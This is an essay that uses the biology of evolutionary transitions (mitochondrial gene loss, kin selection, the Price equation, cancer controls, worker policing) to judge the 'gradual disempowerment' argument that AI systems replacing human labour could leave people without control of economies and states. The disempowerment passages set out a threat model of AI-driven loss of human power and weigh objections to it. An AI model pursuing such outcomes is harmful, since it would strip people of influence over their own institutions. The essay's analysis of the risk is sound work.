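# How component organisms lose autonomy in evolutionary transitions, and what that implies for human disempowerment

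## Transitions in individuality and the idea of gradual disempowerment

Mitochondria, the structures that release most of the usable energy in the cells of plants, animals and fungi, descend from free-living bacteria. About two billion years ago, one such bacterium settled inside a host cell related to the archaea, a group of single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria. Its descendants stayed inside cells and lost most of their genes. A free-living bacterium typically has genes for thousands of proteins, while the most gene-rich mitochondria known have genes for 66 (Chen, Stefely and colleagues, *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life*, 2026). Human mitochondria have genes for only 13, according to the review *Mitochondria and Epigenetic Regulation*. Genes in the cell's nucleus encode about 99% of the different proteins at work in human mitochondria.

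Biologists call an event of this kind a transition in individuality. Some AI researchers have a similar-sounding worry about people, that if AI systems take over the work that economies and governments now need people to do, people might end up as dependent parts of institutions they no longer control. Whether the biology is relevant to that worry depends on why the bacterium's descendants lost their independence and whether similar causes are acting on people.

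### What counts as a transition

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry framed the modern debate in their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. Under their criterion, quoted by Clarke (2014) in *Origins of evolutionary transitions*, entities that could replicate independently before a transition "can replicate only as part of a larger whole" after it. The book also offered a looser definition, any major change in how living things store and transmit information, so its list of eight transitions included the origin of human language. Critics complained that the list had no unity. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* points out that language fails the replication criterion because speaking did not merge free-living people into a higher-level individual. Most biologists now count only the cases in which independent entities became parts of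 a larger individual.

Those cases roughly build on one another. Genes that had copied themselves separately became linked in chromosomes, which a cell copies as one piece. A bacterium and its host became the eukaryotic cell, which has a nucleus. Single cells formed multicellular bodies at least 25 separate times, according to an estimate Clarke cites. Around 150 million years ago, by Clarke's dating, some solitary insects formed eusocial colonies, in which a few members breed and the workers raise the young. None of these transitions was inevitable. Clarke notes that in every case the original organisms also have descendants that never joined a larger whole, so bacteria still live freely and many bees still nest alone.

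In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) set two conditions for a transition. The members of a group must depend on one another, and there must be so little conflict among them that biologists can treat the group as a single organism with a single interest. Honeybee colonies meet both conditions. Colonies of *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, meet the first but have too much conflict to meet the second. Social aphids have little conflict, but their breeders can manage without the helpers. Human societies meet neither condition, so by this standard no human society has gone through a transition.

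The biologist David Queller divided transitions into two kinds. Fraternal transitions unite relatives, such as the cells of one body or the sisters in a hive, and egalitarian transitions unite unrelated partners, such as the bacterium and its host. Szathmáry (2015) explains in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* that the two kinds start from different advantages. Relatives are alike, so they gain at first from numbers or size and only later divide the labour. Unrelated partners differ from the beginning, and each supplies something the other lacks. Kinship restrains conflict in fraternal groups, while the main restraint in egalitarian groups is fairness in reproduction, meaning that neither partner can multiply at the other's expense.

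"Egalitarian" describes the terms on which the partners reproduce, and they can still end up unequal. Rainey (2023), for example, describes mitochondria as in essence subservient to the cell. People and AI systems share no ancestry, so any close union between them would be more like the egalitarian cases than the fraternal ones. The fraternal cases are still useful because biologists understand them better.

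### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

In 1964, William Hamilton explained how natural selection could favour a worker that raises its mother's young instead of its own. Relatives carry copies of the same genes, so an animal can pass on its genes by helping kin reproduce. Relatedness, written *r*, measures how much more likely than chance two individuals are to share a gene. It is 1 for clones, 0.5 for ordinary full siblings and for parent and offspring, and 0.25 for half-siblings. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when *rB* − *C* > 0, where *B* is the benefit to the recipient and *C* is the cost to the helper, both measured in offspring.

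In *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, Bourke (2023) states the rule for an animal that can raise either siblings or its own offspring. Selection favours raising siblings if the number of extra siblings it can raise, times its relatedness to them, exceeds the number of offspring it forgoes, times its relatedness to those. Suppose a young termite can leave the nest and raise two offspring, or stay and help its parents raise three more siblings than they would manage alone. Staying gives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and leaving gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, so selection favours staying. If a new male has replaced the father, the extra young are half-siblings, so staying gives only 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 and selection favours leaving.

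In the first version of the example, the two values of *r* are equal and cancel out. Selection then favors helping whenever it adds more siblings than the helper loses in offspring, even if the difference is small. The values also cancel out among the cells of a clone, where both are 1. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma regards this equality, which in insects requires parents that stay paired for life, as the necessary condition for every fraternal transition. Bourke accepts the condition but thinks it may be incomplete for insects, because families, unlike clones, can have conflicts over matters such as who replaces a dead queen.

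A sterile worker's genes still reach the next generation through its siblings, so on this accounting the worker has not simply lost out. A person whose job goes to an AI system does not benefit in this way, because the system carries none of that person's genes.

### Three things a component can lose

A component organism can lose autonomy in several ways, and one loss can occur without the others. In *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, Wilmsen and Kost (2026) separate an organism's physiology from its capacity to evolve. A mule, for example, has a working body but leaves no descendants, while a virus evolves without a metabolism of its own. This distinction supports separating reproductive autonomy, a component's ability to leave descendants outside the collective, from functional autonomy, its ability to survive without the collective.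 Control, a component's influence over its own actions and those of the collective, also matters for any comparison with politics.

A mitochondrion has lost both kinds of autonomy almost entirely. It cannot live outside a cell, because it depends on the nucleus for nearly all its proteins. But mitochondria still copy their own DNA and divide, and egg cells carry them into the next generation, so a mitochondrial lineage can continue for as long as its hosts do. They also keep a little control, since the 13 proteins that human mitochondria make themselves are all part of the machinery that supplies the cell's energy.

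A skin cell is in almost the opposite position. It keeps a full copy of the genome but has no evolutionary future, since its line of descent ends when the body dies. It also has little control over its own behaviour, because signals from the rest of the body largely govern when it divides. Wilmsen and Kost mention an exception, a transmissible cancer of Tasmanian devils. This line of former body cells now spreads from animal to animal and evolves separately from its hosts. The cells have regained a form of reproductive autonomy but not functional autonomy, because they still need a devil to live in.

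A honeybee worker keeps the most autonomy. She finds food, navigates and stings by herself, though she cannot survive long without a colony. She cannot mate, but unfertilised bee eggs develop into males, so she can still lay eggs that would become sons. Other workers usually find and destroy these eggs, which biologists call policing. Policing also gives workers, collectively, real control over the colony, because they help decide whose sons it raises.

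People today have full reproductive autonomy but limited functional autonomy, since few city dwellers could feed themselves if farms and transport stopped. People have long depended on others in this way and have still voted, gone on strike and started revolutions, so the argument about AI is mainly about whether they keep control.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow catastrophe from AI that requires no plot by the machines and no abrupt jump in their abilities. Most other accounts of AI catastrophe describe a sudden seizure of power. The paper makes six claims.

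The first is that economies, states and cultures broadly, if imperfectly, give people what they want, and that nothing inherent in these systems guarantees they will. The paper calls this tendency to serve people "alignment", a word that AI researchers more often apply to software.

Their second claim is that the alignment has both explicit and implicit sources. The explicit source is what people do to influence institutions, such as voting, choosing what to buy, joining boycotts and going on strike. The implicit source is that institutions need people. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a population that mostly obeys the law without coercion. Even a destructive ideology needs living believers to spread it, which limits the harm it can do. These needs give an institution a reason to keep people fed, educated and tolerably content, whatever its leaders would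 prefer. Kulveit and colleagues think that people underrate the implicit source because nobody has ever seen a society without it, though how far political history supports their view is disputed.

The United States economy still depends heavily on people, both as consumers and as workers. Consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the country produces in a year. Pay for labour is about 60%, a share that Kulveit and colleagues describe as remarkably stable for over a century. The two percentages overlap because they count the same output in two ways, by who buys it and by who earns from it. Most consumers have money to spend because somebody pays them to work, so their explicit power as consumers depends largely on the implicit power they have from working.

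More recent data make the labour share look less stable. GDN Online reported that it stood at 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began its series in 1947. Quartz (2026) had reported a record low of 53.7% for the first quarter. The series covers only nonfarm businesses, so the gap between 52.9% and 60% is partly a difference of measurement. The fall within the series is still large, since Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search company, puts the share at 65% in the early 1950s. Much of that decline came long before current AI, and economists attribute it partly to weaker unions and globalisation. It is therefore poor evidence that AI has begun to displace people on a large scale. Consumer spending did not shrink along with labour's share, which suggests that wages and spending are only loosely linked. Pensions, government transfers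 and investment income presumably filled some of the gap.

The argument depends mostly on the third claim. If AI systems can do the work and the thinking, institutions need people less, and both kinds of alignment weaken together. A strike has little force against an employer who can run the plant without the strikers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are productive or represented. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to accelerate this change, because firms that insist on close human oversight will lose business to firms that let AI make decisions. They also expect companies and students to stop investing in skills that machines seem likely to take over, which would make replacement even more likely.

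Fourth, markets and governments already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff do. Fifth, trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that profit from automation can use the proceeds to shape policy and public opinion, and friendlier policy increases their profits. The sixth claim is that this process ends with people unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and possibly unable to secure their own survival.

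That end state can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people lose control as their share of economic decisions dwindles towards nothing, though they may be richer than ever. In absolute disempowerment, they also struggle to meet basic needs inside a wealthy economy, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. This added danger comes from low functional autonomy, since people who cannot live outside the economy suffer when it stops providing for them.

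Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes only feedback loops that make matters worse. People who see their position slipping can organise, legislate and fight, and Jedlička thinks a forecast that leaves out such conflict is unlikely to come true as written. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that the economic pressure also affects the governments and culture through which people would resist. The objection counts mainly against the fifth and sixth claims, about how far the process runs. It has little bearing on the second and third, since institutions could serve people partly because they need them, even if people would fight hard once that need faded.

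### When a resemblance counts

Mitochondria and wage earners differ so much that comparing them requires a rule for what counts as a match. A counterpart is a process in human reliance on AI that resembles a biological mechanism. The counterpart is close if both the cause and the resulting loss match, and partial if only one does. If neither matches, the mechanism has no counterpart.

A cause of lost autonomy in evolution can match a cause of human disempowerment even if one acts on genes and the other on budgets. For example, selection may remove bacteria that put resources into an ability they no longer use, and competition may remove firms that keep an expensive human department. Losses match when the same thing is lost, whether that is reproductive autonomy, functional autonomy or control. The termite that stays at home has no counterpart in human disempowerment. Its loss is reproductive,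 and the cause is a genetic return through its siblings. Reliance on AI brings nobody a genetic return, and Kulveit and colleagues do not base their argument on people becoming unable to have children.

Dependence on AI and loss of human control need separate checks because either can occur without the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that dependence does not necessarily produce disempowerment. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A society might rely heavily on AI and keep the power to change that. Conversely, people have often lost control to conquerors and dictators, with no AI involved.

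Without such checks, likenesses between societies and organisms are easy to find and prove little. In the nineteenth century, the philosopher Herbert Spencer equated human society with an organism because both have division of labour, hierarchy, communication and transport. The idea later largely fell into disrepute, as Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) recount in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*. It has revived in the past two decades, and some versions now include a future individual made of humans and AI, but Carmel and colleagues call the field largely speculative. The features Spencer noticed were real but were poor guides to what would happen next, because specialisation appears wherever it is advantageous, and cities have had specialised trades and transport for thousands of years without producing a sterile caste.

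The list of transitions can also mislead because it includes only groups that completed one. West and colleagues point out that many cooperative groups are not heading for a transition. Some slime moulds, for instance, live as single cells for many generations and gather into a multicellular body only when conditions turn harsh. Even the completed transitions left free-living relatives, whereas the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be global.

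## How natural selection comes to act on the group

Organisms do not evolve to serve a group just because they live in one. Natural selection spreads a trait when its bearers leave more descendants than others do. A cell that ignores the signals to stop dividing leaves more daughter cells than its neighbours, so selection among cells favours cancer. Animals have evolved defences against cancer because animals also compete to leave offspring, and those whose cells multiplied unchecked left fewer.

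Where the interests of a group and its members conflict, selection can adapt members to the group's needs only if groups also differ in their success and pass on the traits responsible. Biologists were slow to see this. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) recounts that in the first half of the twentieth century they commonly explained behaviour by its benefit to the species, often assuming that whatever helped the individual helped the species too. For a group to become an individual in its own right, groups must form a Darwinian population, a set of things that vary, reproduce and resemble their parents.

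### Cooperators and cheats in two groups

Suppose some organisms live in groups of ten. Cooperators make a substance that helps everyone in their group, and cheats use the substance without making any. Each member leaves 1 + 2*x* offspring, where *x* is the share of cooperators in its group. A cheat leaves 0.3 more, because it doesn't use resources to make the substance.

One group has 8 cooperators and 2 cheats. Each cooperator leaves 2.6 offspring and each cheat leaves 2.9, so the next generation has 20.8 cooperators and 5.8 cheats on average, and the cooperators' share falls from 80% to 78%. The other group has 2 cooperators and 8 cheats. They leave 1.4 and 1.7 offspring each, and the cooperators' share falls from 20% to 17%. Yet the two groups together contain 23.6 cooperators among 43 organisms, so cooperators have risen from 50% to about 55% of the population. The mostly cooperative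 group produced 26.6 of the 43 offspring, which more than made up for the cooperators' loss of share within each group. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

If each group instead has 5 cooperators and 5 cheats, the total is again 43 offspring, but the cooperators' share falls to about 47%. The rules for leaving offspring are the same, but the two groups are now alike, so neither can outgrow the other.

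Even in the favourable case, cooperators gain only temporarily if the groups never break up. If the original two groups kept growing under the same rules, the share of cooperators would peak at about 65% in the fifth generation. After that it would fall, because nearly all the organisms would belong to the more cooperative group, where cheats are still gaining. Cooperators can last only if new groups that differ from one another keep forming.

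In *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009) produced the reversal with two engineered strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Producer cells released a molecule that switched on antibiotic resistance in themselves and their neighbours. Non-producers responded to the molecule but did not make it. With the antibiotic present, non-producers outgrew producers within the mixtures, but mixtures with more producers grew larger. When the researchers pooled ten mixtures, the overall share of producers had risen by about 10 percentage points on average. The producers' advantage would have disappeared if the cultures had been left to grow until they stopped expanding, because they would have ended at similar sizes.

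The experiment shows that the reversal can happen in living populations, but it may not be common in nature. *Evolution-proof inhibitors of public good cooperation* notes that researchers looked for it in small colonies of another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, and found no evidence of it.

### The Price equation

In the early 1970s George Price, a former chemist and science journalist, published an equation that separates the two effects in the example. For groups of equal size it is:

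*W*Δ*P* = Cov(*w*, *p*) + E(*w*Δ*p*)

Here *p* is the share of cooperators in a group, *w* is the average number of offspring per member of that group, and Δ*p* is the change in *p* over one generation. *P* is the share of cooperators in the whole population, and *W* is the average of *w* across groups. E is the average across groups, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if groups with more cooperators leave more offspring. The covariance term measures selection between groups, and the other term measures selection within them.

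Average fitness, *w*, is 2.66 in the group with 8 cooperators and 1.64 in the group with 2, so the average across both groups, *W*, is 2.15. The covariance is 0.153 and the within-group term is −0.048. Dividing each by *W* shows that selection between groups raises the share of cooperators by 7.1 percentage points, while selection within groups lowers it by 2.2 points. The share therefore rises by 4.9 points, from 50% to 54.9%. If each group instead has 5 cooperators, the covariance is zero because the groups do not differ, and selection within groups lowers the share by 3.5 points.

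For this example the equation simplifies to:

*W*Δ*P* = 1.7 Var(*p*) − 0.3 E[*p*(1 − *p*)]

Var(*p*), the variance of *p*, measures how much the groups differ. *p*(1 − *p*) measures how mixed a group is. It is largest when cooperators and cheats are equally common and zero when every member is the same. Moving variation from within groups to between them therefore helps cooperators by both raising the gain and shrinking the loss.

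The result agrees with Hamilton's rule, which weights the benefit of helping by relatedness. *Kin selection theory and the design of cooperative crops* uses a "whole-group" relatedness that counts an organism as a member of its own group. In the example, this equals the fraction of all variation that lies between groups. Cooperators increase as a share of the population if 2 times this relatedness exceeds 0.3, which requires a relatedness above 0.15. Relatedness is 0.36 with the unequal groups and zero with the two groups of 5 and 5.

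Biologists argued for decades over whether kin selection or group selection better explained self-sacrifice. Gardner thinks the Price equation largely settled this by showing that they are two ways of dividing up the same evolutionary change. Critics reply that the equation is true by definition and so explains nothing. Gardner accepts that it predicts nothing without further facts about the organisms, but values it as a general definition of selection. Its most useful feature for a study of lost autonomy is that either selection between groups or selection within them can be stronger, so groups need not prevail over their members or be undermined by them.

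### Founding a group from one cell or one pair

Most animals begin life as a single fertilised egg, and many insect colonies begin with a single breeding pair. This stage, called a bottleneck, makes the members of each new group closely related, so most of the variation in the population lies between groups.

The table below applies the example's rules to populations in which half the organisms are cooperators. In the last two rows, the rules take effect only after randomly chosen founders have multiplied at equal rates and filled their groups. The figures for random groups are averages over many groups.

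| How the groups form | Selection between groups | Selection within groups | Cooperators after one generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cooperators and 5 cheats in every group | 0 points | −3.5 points | 46.5% |
| Ten members drawn at random | +2.0 points | −3.1 points | 48.8% |
| 8 and 2 in one group, 2 and 8 in the other | +7.1 points | −2.2 points | 54.9% |
| Two random founders per group | +9.9 points | −1.7 points | 58.1% |
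| One random founder per group | +19.8 points | 0 points | 69.8% |

Groups of ten drawn at random do not vary enough for cooperators to survive. A cheat that became a cooperator in such a group would gain 0.2 offspring from its own contribution but lose 0.3, a net loss of 0.1. Jones, Meynell and colleagues (2023) explain in *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance* that pooling organisms and regrouping them at random cannot sustain such sacrifices, because the new groups are too similar. Cooperation can persist with a bottleneck because each founder's descendants stay together. Chuang and colleagues tested this by repeatedly pooling their bacteria and starting 288 new cultures from very few cells each. Producers rose from 10% of the population to more than 95% after several rounds.

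If all the members of a group are clones, they share the same evolutionary interests. *Multicellularity in animals* concludes that selection then favours any trait that increases the group's reproduction, even if some cells give up their own reproduction. Mutations still create differences as a body grows, but a new mutant has little time to multiply before the next single-cell bottleneck. A single founder also makes the group's traits more heritable, because a group that grows from one cell of a clonal parent group will usually resemble that parent. The lifelong pairing that Boomsma considers necessary in insects is also a bottleneck, since it limits the founders to one pair.

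*Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* (2016) shows what can happen without close relatedness. Bastiaans and colleagues kept 16 lines of a fungus for 31 generations. In eight lines, neighbouring colonies could fuse and mix their nuclei. The other eight carried a mutation that prevented fusion, so the nuclei within each colony stayed closely related. In the lines that could fuse, selection favoured cheating nuclei that got into more than their share of the spores, even when this reduced the colony's total spore output.

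The other experiment used a slime mould whose cells gather to form a fruiting body, a stalk that holds up spores. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* reports that many lineages could no longer build a fruiting body by themselves after evolving in well-mixed populations. Of the few such lineages that researchers tested against their ancestors, 75% could cheat them, and total spore production fell as these cheats became more common. The ability to act as a group decayed because cells without it could exploit those that still had it.

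### How groups first come to reproduce

In the worked example, a successful group only contributes extra members to the next generation, whereas an animal produces other whole animals with bodies like its own. The usual account explains this more complicated form of reproduction by selection among groups, which requires groups that already reproduce. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, objects that this makes a trait the cause of its own evolution. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, raise the same problem when they ask whether evolution can build units suited to a level of selection that does not yet exist, and they report that the conventional answer is no.

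Sometimes an ability that single cells already have gets around the problem. Laboratory yeast has evolved branching clusters, called snowflake yeast, which reproduce when branches break off. The breaks depend on genes for programmed cell death, which single yeast cells already had. Not every group will start with a suitable ability.

Black, Bourrat and Rainey (2020), in *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality*, propose that the environment can supply the properties a group needs for natural selection to act on it. Rainey illustrates the idea with a pond in which bacteria need oxygen from the surface. They can stay at the surface only by growing on reeds, where each founding cell grows into a mat around the stem. The gaps between reeds keep the mats separate. Mats eventually grow too heavy and sink, and a cell from a surviving mat may then settle on the vacant reed and start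 a new mat that resembles the one it came from. Mats therefore vary, die, reproduce and pass on traits, although no cell has evolved any ability to make that happen. Cells that build short-lived mats tend to disappear along with them.

Black and colleagues modeled this idea mathematically. A single cell founds the population in each patch of food, and its descendants multiply and use up the food. After a fixed time, some cells disperse to fresh patches. Patches with more living cells send out more founders. Mutations can change how fast cells divide. At the initial growth rate, the population of a patch peaked after about 16.5 average cell lifetimes.

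The timing of dispersal, when patches reproduced, determined whether selection favored fast or slow growth. When dispersal came after 10 lifetimes, while cells were still multiplying, fast growers won both within and between patches. When it came after 30 lifetimes, fast growers still beat slow growers within a patch, but they exhausted the food early and had mostly died by the time of dispersal. Slower growth therefore evolved over 200 generations of patches, and patches came to hold more living cells at dispersal than before.

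In the model, some mutations led cells to produce sterile cells, which consumed food but could neither divide nor disperse. These mutations died out unless the sterile cells helped others disperse. When they did help and dispersal came late, the chance that a division produced a sterile cell settled at around 15%. This fits Hamilton's rule, because every patch began with one cell, so the sterile cells were helping close relatives.

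Black and colleagues do not regard the patches as organisms, because selection among patches would end at once if the food were no longer patchy or the cells stopped dispersing. They expect a lasting transition only if the group evolves its own mechanism, such as a regular life cycle, to replace what the environment first provided.

An environment can also favour cooperation by making populations so small that chance outweighs selection. In simulations by Jones and colleagues, a single cooperative mutant took over a selfish population about 4 times in 100,000 when nutrients were plentiful, and about 4 times in 100 when they were scarce. Scarcity kept the selfish population to about 16 cells, too few for the mutant's small disadvantage to matter much. The presence of a cooperative trait therefore does not prove that selection among groups produced it.

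### Red and green bacteria

A group of unrelated partners has the additional problem of passing on both partners in workable proportions. Rainey reports an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell that imitated this situation. They filled 60 wells of a laboratory plate with equal numbers of red and green *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, bacteria that differed only in a fluorescent protein. An equal mixture looks yellow. Every 48 hours they selected 30 of the communities and took two samples of about 100 cells from each to start 60 new ones. The other 30 left no descendants.

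The researchers ran two versions of the experiment, selecting communities at random in one and those closest to yellow in the other. After 35 cycles (70 days), green cells had taken over every community in the random version because they grew faster than red cells. The communities selected for colour were still yellow, because selection among communities had held back selection among cells.

The communities were not yet good at reproducing their own mix of cells. A random sample of 100 cells from an even mixture will typically be about five percentage points off balance, and the faster growth of the green cells adds to the error. Yellow persisted because the researchers kept removing the communities that had drifted furthest from it. They chose the colour arbitrarily, so the result is evidence of how strongly an imposed regime can shape a community, whether or not the regime benefits the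 component cells.

Doulcier, Lambert and colleagues (2020), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity*, simulated what might happen over a much longer period. Their model had 1,000 communities of red and blue cells, each founded by 15 cells. Each generation, the model removed the 20% of communities furthest from an even mixture. Mutations could change how fast cells grew and how strongly the two colours competed. After 9,000 generations, communities returned to an almost even mixture from nearly any starting ratio. When selection for colour stopped, communities with the original traits lost one colour within 10 generations, while the evolved communities stayed mixed for more than 200, even though mutations continued.

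Heredity had improved because the cells now corrected the errors that sampling introduced. Faster growth brought communities to their maximum size within each generation, so the final mixture depended more on competition than on a head start. Red cells came to grow as though blue cells were absent, while blue cells adjusted to the number of red ones. Selection for an equal mixture had thus produced an unequal relationship. The partner that set the numbers was always the one with the smaller maximum population, regardless of which grew faster.

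Very small founding groups hindered this kind of correction, and a sample of one bacterium would have lost a colour altogether. The tight bottleneck that helps relatives can therefore be a problem for unlike partners. The eukaryotic cell avoids this problem because one partner lives inside the other, so a single egg can carry both.

### Conditions a collective must meet

Bourrat (2024), in *Individuality Through Ecology*, lists variation, differences in fitness and heritability as the usual conditions for evolution by natural selection. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, applies the same standard to any proposed union of humans and AI, which would have to reproduce and pass on traits as a unit. A firm or a state might grow, gain influence and outlast all its rivals, but it would not meet this standard if it never produced new firms or states that resembled it.

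The first four conditions below make collectives a Darwinian population. The fifth determines whether selection will shape components to serve the collective when the interests of the two conflict. For each condition, it matters whether the collective meets it unaided or relies on an outside scaffold, because a condition that depends on a scaffold can fail if the scaffold disappears.

1. There are many collectives, and they are separate enough to succeed or fail independently.
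2. They differ in traits that affect their survival or reproduction.
3. Collectives die out, and surviving collectives produce the new ones that replace them.
4. New collectives resemble their parents more than they resemble other collectives. If the components are unrelated partners, they must pass into the next generation together.
5. Selection between collectives is stronger than selection within them. This is likeliest if members of the same collective are much alike, different collectives are not, and collectives that exhaust their resources or neglect shared work leave fewer successors.

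## Suppressing conflict among the components

Founding a group from one cell or one pair weakens selection within it but does not end it. Mutations make the cells of a body differ, sexual reproduction makes siblings differ, and unrelated partners differ from the beginning. Groups that have completed a transition therefore have other ways to stop components from gaining at the expense of the collective, which biologists call conflict suppression. *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Frank 2003) explains that if the members of a group cannot compete with one another, each can leave more descendants only by making the whole group more productive.

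Human societies suppress conflict with police, courts and armies. How well the biology applies to automated versions of these institutions depends largely on who suppresses conflict and who benefits from its suppression.

### Removing the chance to compete

Most animals and plants have two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, puts one of the two copies into each egg or sperm. Each copy normally has an equal chance of being passed on, so neither can become more common than the other through meiosis.

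Some chromosomes get into more than half of a parent's sperm or eggs, which biologists call meiotic drive. Suppose a rare chromosome gets into 90% of a male's sperm but reduces his offspring by a fifth. It still reaches 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 offspring for every one that a normal male fathers, compared with 0.5 for a chromosome passed on at even odds. All the male's other chromosomes lose offspring and gain nothing in return, so selection favours genes elsewhere in the genome that restore the even odds.

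Mitochondria pose a similar problem. If an embryo received them from both parents, two unrelated lineages would share its cells, and the faster-copying lineage could take over even if it supplied less energy. In most species only one parent, usually the mother, passes on mitochondria. This keeps the mitochondria within each body closely related, but it creates a conflict between mitochondrial and nuclear genes over male reproduction. When only mothers pass them on, mitochondria in males leave no descendants in the next generation, and in some plants mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making pollen. That harms the nuclear genes, which also spread through pollen.

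Many animals also separate the germline, the cells that can found the next generation, from the soma early in development. A selfish mutation in a body cell then dies with the body, and there is little time for one to arise in the germline. The biologist Leo Buss proposed that conflict among cells caused this early separation. *Multicellularity in animals* questions this explanation because the first animals probably had so few cells that harmful mutations seldom arose before the animals reproduced. The division between germline and soma therefore more likely began because specialised cells were more productive, and conflict may only have moved the separation earlier in development.

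The best comparative evidence fits a later role for germline separation. *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species* (Ågren, Arnqvist and Rowe, 2024) summarises a study in which Jack Howe and colleagues compared 138 species of animals, plants, fungi, bacteria and other groups. Species that separated the germline early tended to have more types of cell, though animals accounted for most of the pattern. Starting life as a single cell made no detectable difference to the number of cell types. The germline result is a correlation, and early separation might help complex bodies develop for reasons unrelated to conflict.

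Some animals lack both safeguards. Laboratories have kept asexual strains of the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea* for decades. These worms reproduce only by splitting, so they never pass through a single-cell stage, yet they seem to function as well as sexual strains. Individuals from asexual populations, however, carry more varied mitochondria, which gives selection within the body more variation to act on.

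### Controls on cancer

A body cannot prevent every harmful mutation, so it also needs to contain the cells that have them. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* (Bertolaso and Dieli, 2017) describes two sets of controls. One set operates inside a cell and halts its division when something has gone wrong. The other depends on signals from surrounding tissue, which confine a cell to the place that supports it. Large, long-lived species seem to have extra controls. They work well enough that people develop cancer less than once in a lifetime on average, despite having trillions of cells that could become cancerous.

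Bodies have a large advantage over tumours because they inherit defences that have had hundreds of millions of years to improve. Apart from the few cancers that spread to new hosts, each tumour has to evolve from scratch within one body, and whatever it evolves disappears when that body dies. *Multicellularity in animals* argues that most cancers are therefore not cheats in the same sense as an egg-laying worker bee.

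Bertolaso and Dieli also question how much of cancer is due to mutant cells defecting. Researchers have found it hard to demonstrate natural selection among precancerous cells, and some malignant cells can return to normal behaviour. A cell's surroundings may matter as much as its mutations. Some of what looks like policing in a healthy body may thus be ordinary coordination, which keeps cells working together whether or not any would gain by defecting.

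### Frank's model of policing

Policing often costs something to the individual that does it, so selection might be expected to favour leaving the job to others. Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, took up this problem. His 2003 paper gives a version of the model in which an individual's fitness, if grabbing resources is free, is:

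*w* = (1 − *ca*ᵢ) × [*a* + (1 − *a*)*z*ᵢ/*z*] × [1 − (1 − *a*)*z*]

Here *z*ᵢ is how hard the individual tries to grab resources from its neighbours, *a*ᵢ is how much it polices, and *c* sets how much it gives up to do so. *z* and *a* are the group averages. The first bracket is what the individual has left after policing. The second is its share of the group's resources. Policing ensures that a fraction *a* is divided equally, and the rest goes to members in proportion to how hard they grab. The third bracket is the group's output, which falls as unpoliced grabbing increases.

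Without policing, an individual that grabs more gets a larger share of a smaller total. Selection balances these two effects when the level of grabbing, *z*, equals 1 − *r*, where *r* is the individual's average relatedness to its group, counting itself as a member. Group output then equals *r*. Clones (*r* = 1) therefore do not grab at all and produce as much as possible. In a large group of unrelated individuals, *r* is close to zero, so the group produces almost nothing.

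Policing spreads from zero if relatedness, *r*, is below 1 − *c*. Suppose *c* is 0.1, so the threshold is 0.9. If *r* is 0.5, the group begins at half its possible output. An individual then loses 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 per unit of effort on the first small amounts of policing. That policing raises the group's output by 0.5 per unit, a gain of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 when weighted by relatedness. The gain is five times the loss, so policing spreads. If *r* is 0.95, members already restrain themselves and output begins at 0.95. The individual's loss is then 0.095 per unit and the weighted gain is only 0.0475, so policing does not spread.

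In the model, policing in the group with *r* = 0.5 keeps increasing until it blocks all competition. Each member then has a fitness of 0.9 instead of 0.5, nearly as high as in the closely related group that never needed policing. As policing increases, individuals try harder to grab, because each attempt does less damage to the group. When policing blocks half of the competition, *z* settles at 0.67.

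Frank's full model also attaches a fitness penalty to grabbing. Under complete policing, an individual that grabs incurs the penalty and gains nothing, so selection removes the attempt as well as its effects. *When Resistance Is Useless* (2004) calls this kind of restraint "acquiescence" and uses it to explain why many worker insects do not try to reproduce.

The model depends on policing to divide resources fairly, including between members who police and those who do not. Frank notes that in practice the strongest or richest members tend to do most of the policing, because it takes a smaller share of their resources. Even small differences in resources can produce large differences in who polices.

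### Why honeybee workers eat one another's eggs

Male bees come from unfertilised eggs, so they have only one set of chromosomes, and all of a male's sperm are genetically identical. This gives bees some unusual values of *r*. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own sons and 0.25 to the queen's sons, who are her brothers. Her relatedness to other workers' sons depends on how many males the queen mated with, and averages 0.125 + 0.25/*k* if *k* males fathered equal numbers of daughters.

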